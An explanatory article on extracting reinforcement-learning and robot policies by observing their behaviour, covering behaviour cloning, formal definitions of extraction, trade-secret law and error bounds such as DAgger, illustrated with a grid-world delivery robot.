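# Copying robots and game-playing agents by watching them act

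## Policies, trajectories and imitation

A policy is the rule an artificial agent uses to choose actions based on what it perceives. In a game-playing program or a present-day robot, the policy is usually a neural network, and producing a good one can take thousands of hours of human demonstrations or years of simulated practice. But an agent has to act to be useful, and other people can often watch it act. Anyone who records the situations it meets and what it does in each has the data to train a second network, the copy, to behave like the original. Computer scientists call this model extraction, which means reproducing a model from its outputs without access to its files. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presented what it called the first model extraction attack on agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method based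 on trial, error and reward.

### A delivery robot on a grid

A small wheeled robot might carry parcels across a courtyard, represented as a grid of four columns and four rows. The depot is at column 1, row 1, written (1,1). The customer's door is at (3,2), and a parked van blocks (2,2). At each step the robot moves one cell north, south, east or west.

The state at each step consists of the robot's cell, the van's cell and the charge left in the battery. An observation is the part of the state that someone can see. The robot can read its battery gauge, but a neighbour at a window sees only the robot and the van. An action is one of the four moves. Each move brings a reward, a number the designer uses to mark good and bad outcomes. Here every move subtracts 1 and arriving at the door adds 10.

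Suppose the robot drives east, east and then north. The sequence of states and actions in that run is a trajectory. Its rewards are −1, −1 and 9 (the bonus of 10 minus the 1-point penalty for the last move), and their total, 7, is the return. Many definitions also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that earlier rewards count more. With γ = 0.9, the return for the same run is −1 − 0.9 + 7.29 = 5.39.

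Researchers write the policy as π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If π(east | depot) is 0.9, the robot goes east from the depot nine times in ten. An observer can't see this probability, and Chen and colleagues point out that in practice one usually captures only the action the agent took, so they also write the policy as a plain function, π(s) = a.

Reinforcement learning is one way to produce such a policy. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describe it as learning through trial and error to act so as to maximise the accumulated return. The robot starts with arbitrary probabilities for its moves and wanders about the courtyard. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm compares each run's return with the return it predicted, then raises the probability of moves that led to better results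 than expected and lowers the rest. Over many runs the average return rises. The algorithm searches for the policy π that maximises J(π) = E[R(τ)], where R(τ) is the return of a trajectory τ and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The robot learns the detour around the van without anyone programming it, because runs that include the detour score better. After training, the policy picks each move from what the robot perceives, without using a score.

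### What the owner keeps private

A rival would like to have several things that the delivery robot's owner holds: the weights, which are the numbers inside the network that hold everything it has learned, the training data, the reward design, and the simulator in which the robot practised. The reward design is just two numbers on the grid, but in a product it may be the result of long tuning. None of this has to leave the company in readable form. Chen and colleagues describe commercial agents as black boxes whose makers disclose neither the design nor the parameters. The copyist in their scenario doesn't know the network's structure or training algorithm and gets no probabilities, but can run the agent in its ordinary surroundings and record states and actions.

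In a robot, several steps separate the state of the world from the movement a bystander sees. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in robots that run on large pretrained models, divides a robot into a chain of modules. Sensors turn the state of the world into an observation. The policy turns the observation, and a plan if there is one, into an action. A controller converts the action into motor commands that the joints can physically carry out, and the hardware executes them. A bystander with a camera can film the scene and the movement, but has to infer the image that reached the policy and the exact action it produced. This is hard for a hand with five fingers, but takes no effort on the grid, where the cell and the direction are visible.

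### Behaviour cloning

Imitation learning trains a policy from another agent's behaviour instead of from reward alone. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the agent's action from the state. Chen and colleagues based their attack on the observation that extracting a policy and imitating an expert are effectively the same task.

The first step is to collect pairs of states and actions. The neighbour at the window watches one delivery and writes down three rows.

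| Step | State as the neighbour sees it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot at (1,1), van at (2,2) | east |
| 2 | robot at (2,1), van at (2,2) | east |
| 3 | robot at (3,1), van at (2,2) | north |

The table has no column for reward. The neighbour does not know, or need to know, that each move gives a reward of −1 or that reaching the door gives a reward of 10.

Next comes a fresh network that takes a state as input and gives a probability for each of the four moves. Before training it might put 0.25 on every move. For each row, the copyist looks up the probability that the network gives to the recorded action, takes the logarithm, and adds the results:

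Σ log π(a|s), summed over all recorded pairs.

For the untrained network the sum is 3 × ln 0.25, or about −4.16. A standard optimisation routine calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the sum, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Once the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to each recorded action, the sum is about −0.32. Its maximum is 0, reached when the network is certain of every recorded action. Maximising the sum therefore makes the recorded behaviour as probable as possible under the network. The trained network can then control a robot by itself.

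The three rows don't cover the northern half of the courtyard or a day without the van. A copy that strays into such a state may make another mistake there and drift further, a problem known as compounding error. The missing battery gauge causes a separate problem. Suppose the original turns back to the depot whenever its charge runs low, which happens in one run out of ten. The neighbour's records then show the robot at (2,1) going east nine times and west once, with nothing to distinguish the cases. The copy maximizes the sum of logarithms by also turning west one time in ten, at random, whatever its own charge.

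### How working robots get their policies

Behaviour cloning learns from records of behaviour, so it can be used however the original agent acquired its policy. This helps when copying robots, because many robots now in use are not pure reinforcement-learning agents. Much current development goes into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the name to RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as text tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. To build a VLA, developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output actions as well.

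Kadam and Parsa write the result as π(A | o). The observation o contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and A is a chunk, a short run of future actions that the network predicts together. A delivery robot of this type would receive a picture of the courtyard and the words "take this to the blue door", and output wheel commands. Chunks are the norm for arms and hands, but most navigation models still predict one step at a time. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters and run only a few times per second, so the chunk keeps the robot moving while the network computes the next one.

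These models learn chiefly by imitation. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average of log π(actions | observation, instruction) over a set of demonstrations. This is the objective from the grid example with an instruction added. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) formally describes each demonstration as a trajectory of paired observations and actions, together with an instruction. Some VLAs produce continuous joint movements by methods that give no usable probability, so their builders minimise some other measure of the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions.

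The demonstrations come largely from people. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records data from its cameras and joints. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, finds that the method is still widely used because its recordings match what the robot's body can do, but that it is expensive because every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator. He adds that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Ruwitch (2026), in *Circuit training*, visited a Chinese company, Wuwen AI, where a 20-year-old used virtual-reality controllers to make a humanoid robot repeatedly pick up paper cups and drop them into a bin, producing data for programming other robots. Kadam and Parsa list about 10,000 hours of robot data for one 2024 model and about 20,000 for a 2026 model, and they describe developers supplementing it with film of people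 using their hands and with millions of simulated trajectories.

After this broad stage, the developer adapts the model to a particular robot using tens to hundreds of demonstrations on that robot, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). Commercial deployments follow this pattern. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that builds VLAs, published accounts by two customers, one whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat and one whose robots pack orders in warehouses. Both used this second round of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning. The packing firm reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model had trouble. The customers are well placed to know how their robots were trained, but they are not neutral judges of performance because they were writing on their supplier's website.

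*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure from the same company that adds reinforcement learning to imitation, starting from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these records to predict how far the robot is from finishing. By comparing its predictions before and after an action, the researchers estimate whether that action helped more than expected. They then train the policy on all the data, good and bad, with each action tagged as better than expected or not, and condition on the favourable tag to get the improved behaviour. On some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The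 policy is still trained by supervised prediction of recorded actions, and reinforcement learning adds the estimate of which actions are worth repeating.

Walking is the main exception, where reinforcement learning matters more than imitation. Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that several makers of four-legged robots, including Boston Dynamics, had built reinforcement learning into their products, and that researchers typically trained walking policies in simulation before moving them to real robots. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid maker Figure, describes the same approach. Thousands of virtual robots with slightly different bodies practise in parallel, gaining years of experience in a few hours, and the resulting controller works on the physical robot without further tuning. The distinction between the methods has since become less clear.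 The whole-body controller in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* combines reinforcement learning in simulation with more than 1,000 hours of human motion data.

One robot may thus carry two policies, a VLA that learned from people and a walking controller beneath it that learned by trial and error in a simulator. Someone copying the robot might want either. The log of a robot doing its job is already training data for its owner. Physical Intelligence's warehouse customer treats each human intervention as new data for the next model, and recent systems described in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* learn from the policy's own runs, which are labelled for quality. A rival with the same log would have the same training data, but a rival with only video filmed from the street would have less, because it lacks the robot's own camera images and joint readings.

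### Two other ways to lose a policy

An intruder who gets into the device or server running the model can take the file that contains its exact weights. That file may not be on the robot, since many of the large models Kadam and Parsa compared run on a separate workstation or in the cloud.

Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws. An attacker who can measure them may deduce facts about the network that its outputs do not reveal.

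Copying an agent from its behaviour requires no break-in and no instruments on the chip. It produces a new network with its own weights, which may match the original's performance (accuracy extraction) or reproduce its behaviour, including its mistakes (fidelity extraction). Chen and colleagues do not try to recover the original weights, because different weights can produce identical outputs and someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which set the owner holds.

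## What counts as stealing a policy

Someone who watches the delivery robot may want to match its return, copy its moves, or recover its weights. A copy can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the other two, so each needs its own test.

### Equal performance and equal behaviour

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, drew the line between accuracy and fidelity for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Let f be the original, g the copy, and N the number of test inputs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of model-stealing attacks, give formulas that amount to these:

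accuracy = (number of inputs x for which g(x) is the correct answer) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) / N

Suppose the original classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that gives the same answers as the original has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. A copy that classifies every photograph correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because its answers differ from the original's on the ten photographs the original got wrong.

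A policy's actions can rarely be checked against a list of correct ones, so Chen and colleagues measure its accuracy by return. On a day when the van is away, there are three shortest routes from the depot to the customer's door: east-east-north, east-north-east and north-east-east. Each gives a return of 7. If the original policy always takes the first route listed and the copy always takes the last, they perform equally well, though their routes differ from the first move.

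Suppose the van is back in place, but the original now always drives one cell too far east, goes north and comes back west, for a return of 5. A fidelity copy has to overshoot in the same way, while an accuracy copy can take any route that returns 5.

What a copy must reproduce depends on the copyist's purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the copyist wants a product without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the copyist wants a stand-in for preparing an attack on the original. A thief would rather not copy the original's mistakes, but a player who wants to practise beating a game agent in private needs a copy that makes the same ones.

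Fidelity also depends on which situations the tester picks. Jagielski and colleagues define it relative to a distribution of inputs, which sets how often each input appears in the test. A copy might match the robot perfectly on ordinary deliveries but act differently when a dog blocks its path.

### Why behaviour cannot fix the weights

Jagielski and colleagues use the name "exact extraction" for recovering every weight of the original, and they show that it is impossible for the most common kind of network because different weights can produce the same outputs. A typical artificial neuron multiplies its input by one weight, replaces a negative result with 0, and passes the result on through another weight. Weights of 2 and 3 turn a positive input x into 6x, and so do weights of 20 and 0.3. Both pairs turn negative inputs into 0, so someone who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell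 which pair the network uses.

The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. Most of the agents that Chen and colleagues trained had hidden layers of 64 neurons, and 64 neurons can be arranged in about 10^89 orders without changing the output. A "dead" neuron, one that never contributes to the output, can have any weights.

Someone who has only a network's inputs and outputs can at most recover some network that computes the same function. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction, and they achieved it for two-layer networks, using outputs precise to about 16 digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes a method borrowed from code-breaking that also works on deeper networks. The attacker submits pairs of inputs that differ in only a few entries, traces the effect on the output, and works out the layers one by one. Both methods need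 detailed numerical outputs for inputs that the attacker chooses. A neighbour watching a robot through a window sees only its actions, such as a turn to the east, and doesn't choose its inputs.

Even with numerical outputs, some networks take too many queries to extract in practice. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks that require on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can have and the network is 3k neurons wide. For a width of 30 and 8-bit pixels, that is 256^10, or about 10^24 queries. These networks output zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to find by chance the rare inputs where they don't. A policy could have the same property. If the delivery robot behaves unusually only when someone holds up a particular sign, a neighbour could watch it for years without finding out.

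They also prove that checking whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Two companies could give a court their networks' weights, and experts might still be unable to prove that the networks are equivalent.

### The (δ, ξ) definition

Chen and colleagues put performance and behaviour into one definition. Let π* be the original and π the copy. Take a sequence of states s₁, …, s_T, and at each state s_i write a_i* for the original's action and a_i for the copy's. The copyist has carried out a (δ, ξ)-extraction if two conditions hold for every such sequence:

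|E[Σ r(s_i, a_i*)] − E[Σ r(s_i, a_i)]| ≤ δ

E[d({a₁*, …, a_T*}, {a₁, …, a_T})] ≤ ξ

Here r is the reward, E is an average over the randomness in the policies, and d is a distance between the two policies' action probabilities. For d, Chen and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. δ is the tolerance for differences in performance and ξ is the tolerance for differences in behaviour, so smaller values mean a closer copy.

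They then prove a theorem meant to show that extraction reduces to imitation learning. They call a learning method an ε-imitation algorithm if, for every sequence of states, the expected distance between the copy's actions and the original's is at most ε. In the proof, a copyist with such a method feeds randomly chosen sequences of states to the original, records its actions, trains a copy, and repeats until the copy is good enough. The theorem depends on three premises.

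**The copyist searches the right set of policies.** This set, called the hypothesis class, must be the same for the extraction as for the imitation task. For neural networks, this most naturally means that the copyist's network must be able to represent the original. Chen and colleagues read the requirement more narrowly and conclude that the copyist should use the owner's training algorithm, so their attack starts by guessing it. That conclusion doesn't follow, since two algorithms can search the same set of networks and settle on different ones. Knowing the algorithm may still help in practice, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

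**The disagreements are worth little.** Let t_ε be the expected number of steps at which the copy and the original act differently. The largest reward obtainable from that many actions must be below δ. The idea is that policies which disagree on only a few steps must earn similar rewards if no step earns much. As printed, the bound fails when rewards can be negative. On the path (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), the original earns 7. A copy that differs only by going east at the last of these cells earns −3, so the gap is 10. The largest reward for a single action in the courtyard is 9, so a δ of 9.5 meets the condition even though the gap is larger than δ. Using the largest difference between the rewards of two actions, which here is 10, fixes the bound.

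**The imitation is close enough.** The paper states this as ξ ≤ ε_δ, where ε_δ is the precision of the copyist's imitation algorithm. This looks like a slip, because the algorithm only guarantees a distance of at most ε_δ, so the copy is guaranteed to stay within ξ only if ε_δ ≤ ξ. Chen and colleagues set the two numbers equal in their experiments, which satisfies both inequalities.

The behavioural half of the theorem is true by definition once the inequality is reversed, because the conditions for fidelity and imitation are the same formula with different letters. The proof also assumes that the copyist can choose the states, but an attacker who records normal operation can't, and may never see how the agent handles unusual ones.

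### A copy that leaves the recorded path

A more serious problem with the definition is that both of its conditions compare the policies on the same list of states, but in a real run each action helps determine the next state.

Suppose a copy of the delivery robot makes one mistake, going north from the depot instead of east. On the recorded list of states, it goes north at (1,1), east at (2,1) and north at (3,1). Its rewards are −1, −1 and 9, which total 7, the same as the original's, because the calculation puts the robot back on the recorded path after its mistake. In the courtyard, the copy would be at (1,2), a cell the neighbour never saw the original enter, with the van blocking the way east. If it then moves back and forth between north and south until a 20-move limit ends the run, its return is −20, so the real gap is 27, while the formula gives 0.

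A copyist has a log of ordinary deliveries, which can't guarantee that the copy stays close to the original in every possible state. The theorem assumes this closeness. One could defend the definition by pointing to the words "for every sequence", since a copy that stayed that close would also act correctly at (1,2). But a policy that is almost right everywhere can still lose a great deal through one rare mistake that no later action can undo, such as driving off a kerb.

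A better definition would compare the average returns, J(π*) and J(π), when each policy runs by itself from the states it reaches. Chen and colleagues did this in their experiments by running the copies in the game and recording the reward for each episode. Those results don't depend on the theorem.

### Hard cases

Noughts and crosses is a solved game, meaning that the best play from every position is known. Two companies could independently train agents that play it perfectly. If the opponent opens in a corner, both agents will reply in the centre, the only move that avoids a forced loss. On an empty board, all nine squares lead to a draw with good play, and the agents may well choose different ones. A fidelity score averaged over many positions will be high partly because the game leaves so little choice. Under the (δ, ξ) conditions, one agent would count as an extraction of the other,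 because the conditions measure only how similar the two policies are, regardless of how the second was made.

Shared mistakes and shared arbitrary choices are better evidence of copying, and most tasks leave more room for them than noughts and crosses does. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes a study in which an attacker with the original's training data and settings still reached at most 93.4% fidelity, because training involves randomness. Chen and colleagues likewise found that agents trained independently with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the original. Near-perfect agreement would therefore be more suspicious in a complicated game than in noughts and crosses.

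A person who studies a program's matches for a month and adopts its openings has learned from recorded states and actions, just as a behaviour-cloning algorithm does. The person's fidelity may be close to 100% in opening positions but low over whole games. Few people would call this stealing. Another program that learned the same openings from the same matches would get the same fidelity score, but it could also study every match ever published, and its owner could run a thousand instances of it. These differences may matter, but the definition doesn't account for them.

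A rival might copy only one tactic. Suppose the delivery robot's owner spent months teaching it to pass parked vans safely, and a competitor clones that manoeuvre but writes the rest of its policy itself. The copy's fidelity is low overall but close to perfect in states with a parked van nearby, and those may be the states that customers pay for. No formula determines which states the tester should choose.

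Chen and colleagues' formal definition of accuracy extraction can exclude a copy that outperforms the original. Suppose a copyist clones the robot that overshoots and removes that habit, so that the copy earns 7 and the original 5. Chen and colleagues say that accuracy extraction means matching or exceeding the original, but their formula takes the absolute value of the gap, so the improved robot fails when δ is 1. It may also fail the fidelity condition, because it no longer overshoots. If it fails both, no extraction took place under the definition, even though the owner now faces a stronger competitor than a faithful copy would have been. Requiring only that J(π) be at least J(π*) − δ would fix the accuracy condition.

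Imitation may also be only the first stage of training. Suppose a rival clones the robot, then improves the clone by trial and error for a month, and the final policy resembles the original very little. The rival still gained a head start by skipping the stage at which an untrained robot hardly ever reaches the door. Comparing the two finished policies could easily miss the copying, although the rival's training records would show it. Chen and colleagues also mention the opposite order, in which a copyist saves time by starting with an agent already trained on the same task and then imitating the target.

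Engineers also copy policies with permission. In knowledge distillation, they train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, usually so that it will run on cheaper hardware. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that some versions need only the large network's outputs and would work equally well for stealing. An owner who distils the delivery robot's policy to run on a cheaper robot could satisfy every condition of the (δ, ξ) definition without wronging anybody. Whether copying is theft is a legal question that depends on consent and on how the copyist got the data.

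### Observation under trade-secret law

Oliynyk and colleagues write that the law protects machine-learning models as trade secrets. Under both the European and the American statutes, someone who acquires a secret can also be liable if they know, or should know, that it was stolen. The paper's claim that owners have no legal protection once a model leaks is therefore too strong. Copying by observation is harder for the owner to challenge, because there may have been no theft.

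Article 3 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943*) lists lawful ways of acquiring a trade secret. One is independent discovery, which covers the two noughts-and-crosses companies. Another is the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that has been made available to the public, or of one that the acquirer lawfully possesses and has no valid legal duty to limit what they learn from.

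A robot on sale in a shop is plainly available to the public. It is less certain whether a robot that its maker operates on public pavements but never sells is too, since people can watch it but can't take it home and test it. The article mentions observation separately from disassembly, which favours the watcher. The status of a game agent that people can reach only through an account is even less certain, because having the account may place a duty on the user.

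There may also be no secret left to protect. The directive's explanatory recitals exclude from the definition of a trade secret any information that is readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. A single move made in public is surely readily accessible, but the owner would answer that the whole rule linking millions of situations to actions is not, even if anyone can see each action. A separate European Union directive, on computer programs, entitles a lawful user to observe and test how a program works in order to find its underlying ideas and principles. This might help someone who bought a game with the agent inside it, but not a passer-by, and a cloned network is not obviously an "idea" or a "principle".

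In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has value because others can't readily find it out by proper means. The Act's definition of improper means, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation.

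Behaviour cloning only partly fits the description of reverse engineering in the American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in a handbook for lawyers. The chapter describes the practice as examining an item to learn how it works and make a duplicate or a better product without access to the plans. Cloning makes a duplicate but does little to show how the original works, because the copyist ends up with a second network that may be as hard to understand as the first. The chapter also cites an authoritative summary of American law under which analysing publicly available products or information is not improper, whether or not it counts as reverse engineering.

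The exception applies only if the copyist actually reverse engineered the secret. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* advises prosecutors that a defendant can't escape by claiming that reverse engineering could have revealed it. A rival who breaks into a server and takes the weights therefore can't use as a defence that filming the robot over time would have produced an equally good one.

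### Contracts, patents and improper collection

An owner can seek more protection by contract. The Trade Secrets Directive's recitals treat reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise, though the law may limit such agreements. Article 4 makes it unlawful to use a secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use, and the American statute has a similar rule. A company that leases out warehouse robots could therefore forbid its customers to train other policies on the robots' logs, and a game publisher could put the same ban in its terms of service. These terms bind only the people who accept them, so they would not bind a neighbour who watches a robot through a window.

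Patents work without any agreement or secrecy. In return for publishing an invention, the owner can stop others from using it for a limited time, even if they came up with it independently. A patent on a way of gripping cloth could cover a cloned robot that grips cloth the same way. A patent on the owner's training method would be much less useful, because someone copying the robot can train the clone by a different method.

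How someone collects data can also make otherwise lawful watching unlawful. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a company that kept a database of insurance rates and let the public look up individual quotes on a website. Competitors used a program to collect the quotes in bulk. The lower court had reasoned that quotes available to everyone couldn't be stolen this way, but the appeals court sent the case back. In a passage reprinted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020), the judges said that looking up quotes by hand would probably never be improper, but that using a bot to collect more than anyone feasibly could by hand might be.

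When the case returned, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld the finding of misappropriation. The defendants had taken between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. The judges accepted that the whole collection could be a trade secret even if no single quote was. They did not need to know what share of the database the defendants had taken, because it was enough to make them a competitive threat.

The owner of a game agent could find much support in the 2020 opinion. Each move is public, but a person could study only a few hundred games, while a program could gather the millions that a good clone might require. The opinion also relied on an older case in which photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont had left open to view from the air. The photographers broke no aviation rule, but the court held that they had acquired DuPont's secret improperly.

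But the ruling is narrower than this makes it sound. In 2024 the judges stressed that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, may be perfectly legitimate. They objected to the defendants' deception in copying the arrangement of Compulife's code to extract the quotes. The defendants also never argued that they had reverse-engineered anything, so the 2020 opinion left that question open, and someone accused of copying a policy would certainly raise it. Finally, the quotes came directly from the database that Compulife was protecting, whereas a log of an agent's moves contains none of the owner's weights.

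If a court did find improper collection, the hard cases would be easier for the owner to win. The 2020 opinion adopts a broad definition of "use" that covers any exploitation of a secret likely to injure its owner or enrich the defendant. Taking a single tactic could qualify, and so could using a clone as the starting point for further training.

The copyright half of the 2024 judgment uses a technique that could help with the opposite problem, agents that merely look alike. Compulife complained that its competitors had copied 84% of its code. Before comparing two programs, a court sets aside the elements anyone may use, such as obvious names and standard formatting. By the lower court's count, the copied lines that remained came to 27 out of 347, although the appeals judges told it to reconsider whether the arrangement of the code deserved protection. An expert comparing two game agents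 could similarly discard the moves any competent player would make and compare the rest.

### What owners and copyists can argue

Owners have a strong complaint that they pay for the demonstrations, the failed training runs and the engineers, while a rival who clones the result can charge less because it skipped much of that expense. In the directive's recitals, the European Union acknowledges the problem of "parasitic copying" of products that are easy to reverse-engineer, and suggests that the European Commission consider whether to act. Owners can add that secrecy isn't a realistic option for them, because a manufacturer can hide its process inside a factory but a delivery robot has to work in public. On this view, they are in a similar position to DuPont, which did not lose its rights by failing to put a roof over its whole plant.

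Copyists can reply that the directive creates no exclusive right in secret know-how, in order to encourage innovation and competition. An owner who wants an exclusive right can apply for a patent, which requires disclosure and eventually expires. Protecting whatever a robot does in public would give the owner something stronger than a patent, with no disclosure and no end date. Cloning also takes effort. Chen and colleagues estimate that the imitation stage takes about as much as training a new model from scratch, although that counts computation and leaves out the owner's work to find a design that works.

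Under the statutes as now worded, people who copy an agent have the better case as long as they watch one that operates openly, sign nothing and deceive nobody. Their case weakens if they open accounts under terms that forbid copying, or lie to get access. Bulk automated recording without deception falls in between. *Compulife* gives owners an argument against it, but not a settled rule.

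## Why acting in public gives a policy away

A photo classifier computes a score for every class, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Chen and colleagues point out that earlier extraction attacks relied on these scores, on gradients (how the output shifts when the input changes) or on side channels. The classifier's owner can withhold the scores and still give the customer a useful answer by returning only the word "cat". The delivery robot's owner can't hide its output this way, because the output is the move itself, and each visible move is a labelled example for behaviour cloning.

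A copyist can train a model on a classifier's labels alone, so hiding the scores doesn't make the classifier safe. But its owner decides who may send it photographs and can count how many they send, and the copyist has to find photographs worth sending. A robot working in the street shows observers its inputs as well as its actions. Each move takes it to the next situation, so a log of its work collects the situations that the job involves.

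Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that longer runs don't generally reduce a copy's error rate, even though they contain more examples, because the steps within a run depend on one another. A neighbour who films the same three-step delivery 50 times has 150 rows of data, but only three different ones.

### Four levels of access

How much a copyist learns depends on how they reach the agent. The table lists four levels, from strongest to weakest.

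| Access | What the copyist can do | Delivery robot | Game agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Choose any state and record the action | Place the robot at (1,2), facing a dog | Set up any position and get a move |
| Normal operation | Run the agent in its usual environment and record it | Rent the robot and send it on deliveries | Start new matches against it |
| Records | Study states and actions that someone else logged | Obtain the owner's delivery log | Download published matches |
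| Video | Watch from outside | Film from a window | Record a stream of the screen |

Chen and colleagues assume normal operation, so their copyist can start new runs but can't manipulate the states that follow. A copyist who has only records or video can't start new runs either.

Query access matters most when the original never reaches the revealing situation in ordinary operation. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two possible originals and one special state that identifies which of them the copyist faces. The original never enters that state, so no log, however long, shows which one it is. A copyist who deliberately steers into that state can find out in a few runs. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but a real robot might have similar states, such as a blocked exit or a flat tyre.

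### What a camera records

A person with a camera gets neither the robot's inputs nor its commands. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, give a name to what remains. They were writing about an auditor who looks for a watermark, a secret pattern in a policy's behaviour, but the definition fits a copyist equally well. A remote sensor samples the robot at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and each sample is

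G_i = g(s(t_i)) + η_i

where s(t_i) is the true state, g turns it into something visible, such as a speed estimated from video, and η_i is measurement error. The list of these samples is a glimpse sequence. It contains no actions.

Amir and colleagues identify three obstacles between a glimpse sequence and the policy.

An observer doesn't know the timing of the actions, because the policy and the camera run on separate clocks and the recording may start at any point in the run. In one experiment, the policy chose about 1,000 actions in 50 seconds, or 20 a second. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would catch some actions once and others twice, without marking where one ends and the next begins.

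The copyist also doesn't know the robot's dynamics. The policy may command a torque, a twisting force at a joint, but the camera records only the resulting movement, which also depends on weight and friction. To infer the force, a copyist needs the acceleration, which takes at least three successive positions to calculate. If each position may be off by 1 millimetre, the errors can add up to 4 millimetres. At 30 pictures a second, the calculation multiplies that by 900, so the acceleration may be wrong by 3.6 metres per second squared, over a third of the acceleration due to gravity.

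The last obstacle is noise. For an auditor looking for the faint watermark used by Amir and colleagues, the robot's main behaviour is interference. A copyist wants to recover that behaviour, so only disturbances and sensor errors count as noise. The auditor, however, has the advantage of holding a secret key and knowing what pattern to look for. Amir and colleagues detected their watermark reliably from video, but this doesn't show that a copyist could recover the actions from the same video.

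Readings from the robot's own sensors avoid the timing problem but not the other two. A log of joint positions without the commands is therefore more useful than video but less useful than a record of both positions and commands. Behaviour cloning requires recorded actions, so learning from video alone needs different methods.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a copyist with good records trains a copy that picks the wrong action once in 1,000 steps. Whether this is good enough depends on how long the task is.

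Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had already proved. Let T be the number of steps and ε the copy's error rate in the states that the original visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the original + εT².

One factor of T arises because the copy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps. The other arises because that mistake may lead to states the records don't cover, where the copy can lose up to 1 at every remaining step.

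With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and T = 200 steps, the extra loss is at most 0.001 × 200² = 40, out of a possible 200. If every step carries the same risk and nothing goes right after the first mistake, about 18% of runs contain a mistake and the average loss is about 19. The bound is roughly double that, but Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the loss does grow with the square of the task's length. At the same error rate, a task of 400 steps has a bound of 160.

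Their own contribution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains the copy on its own mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Let the original act, record its states and actions, and train a first copy.
2. Let the copy act and record the states that it reaches.
3. Find out what the original would do in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to the data, train a new copy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

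If a copy of the delivery robot wrongly goes north from the depot to (1,2), the copyist obtains the action the original would take there, so the next copy can return from that position.

With enough rounds, the bound for the best copy becomes

expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the original + uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over right afterwards. In the worked case, uTε is 0.2 × u, compared with 40 for plain cloning. A wrong move in the courtyard wastes at most two moves, one out and one back. Each move costs 1, so u is 2 and uTε is 0.4. But if the robot can drive off a kerb and get stuck for the rest of the run, u may be as large as 200, which makes uTε 40, the same as for plain cloning.

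The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε means different things in the two formulas. For cloning, it is the error rate in the original's states. For DAgger, it is the lowest average error that a single policy can achieve over the states visited in all the rounds, including the unusual ones that early copies reached. That wider range may be harder for a network to learn. Still, DAgger did better than earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game, where the original was a person, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where it was a planning program.

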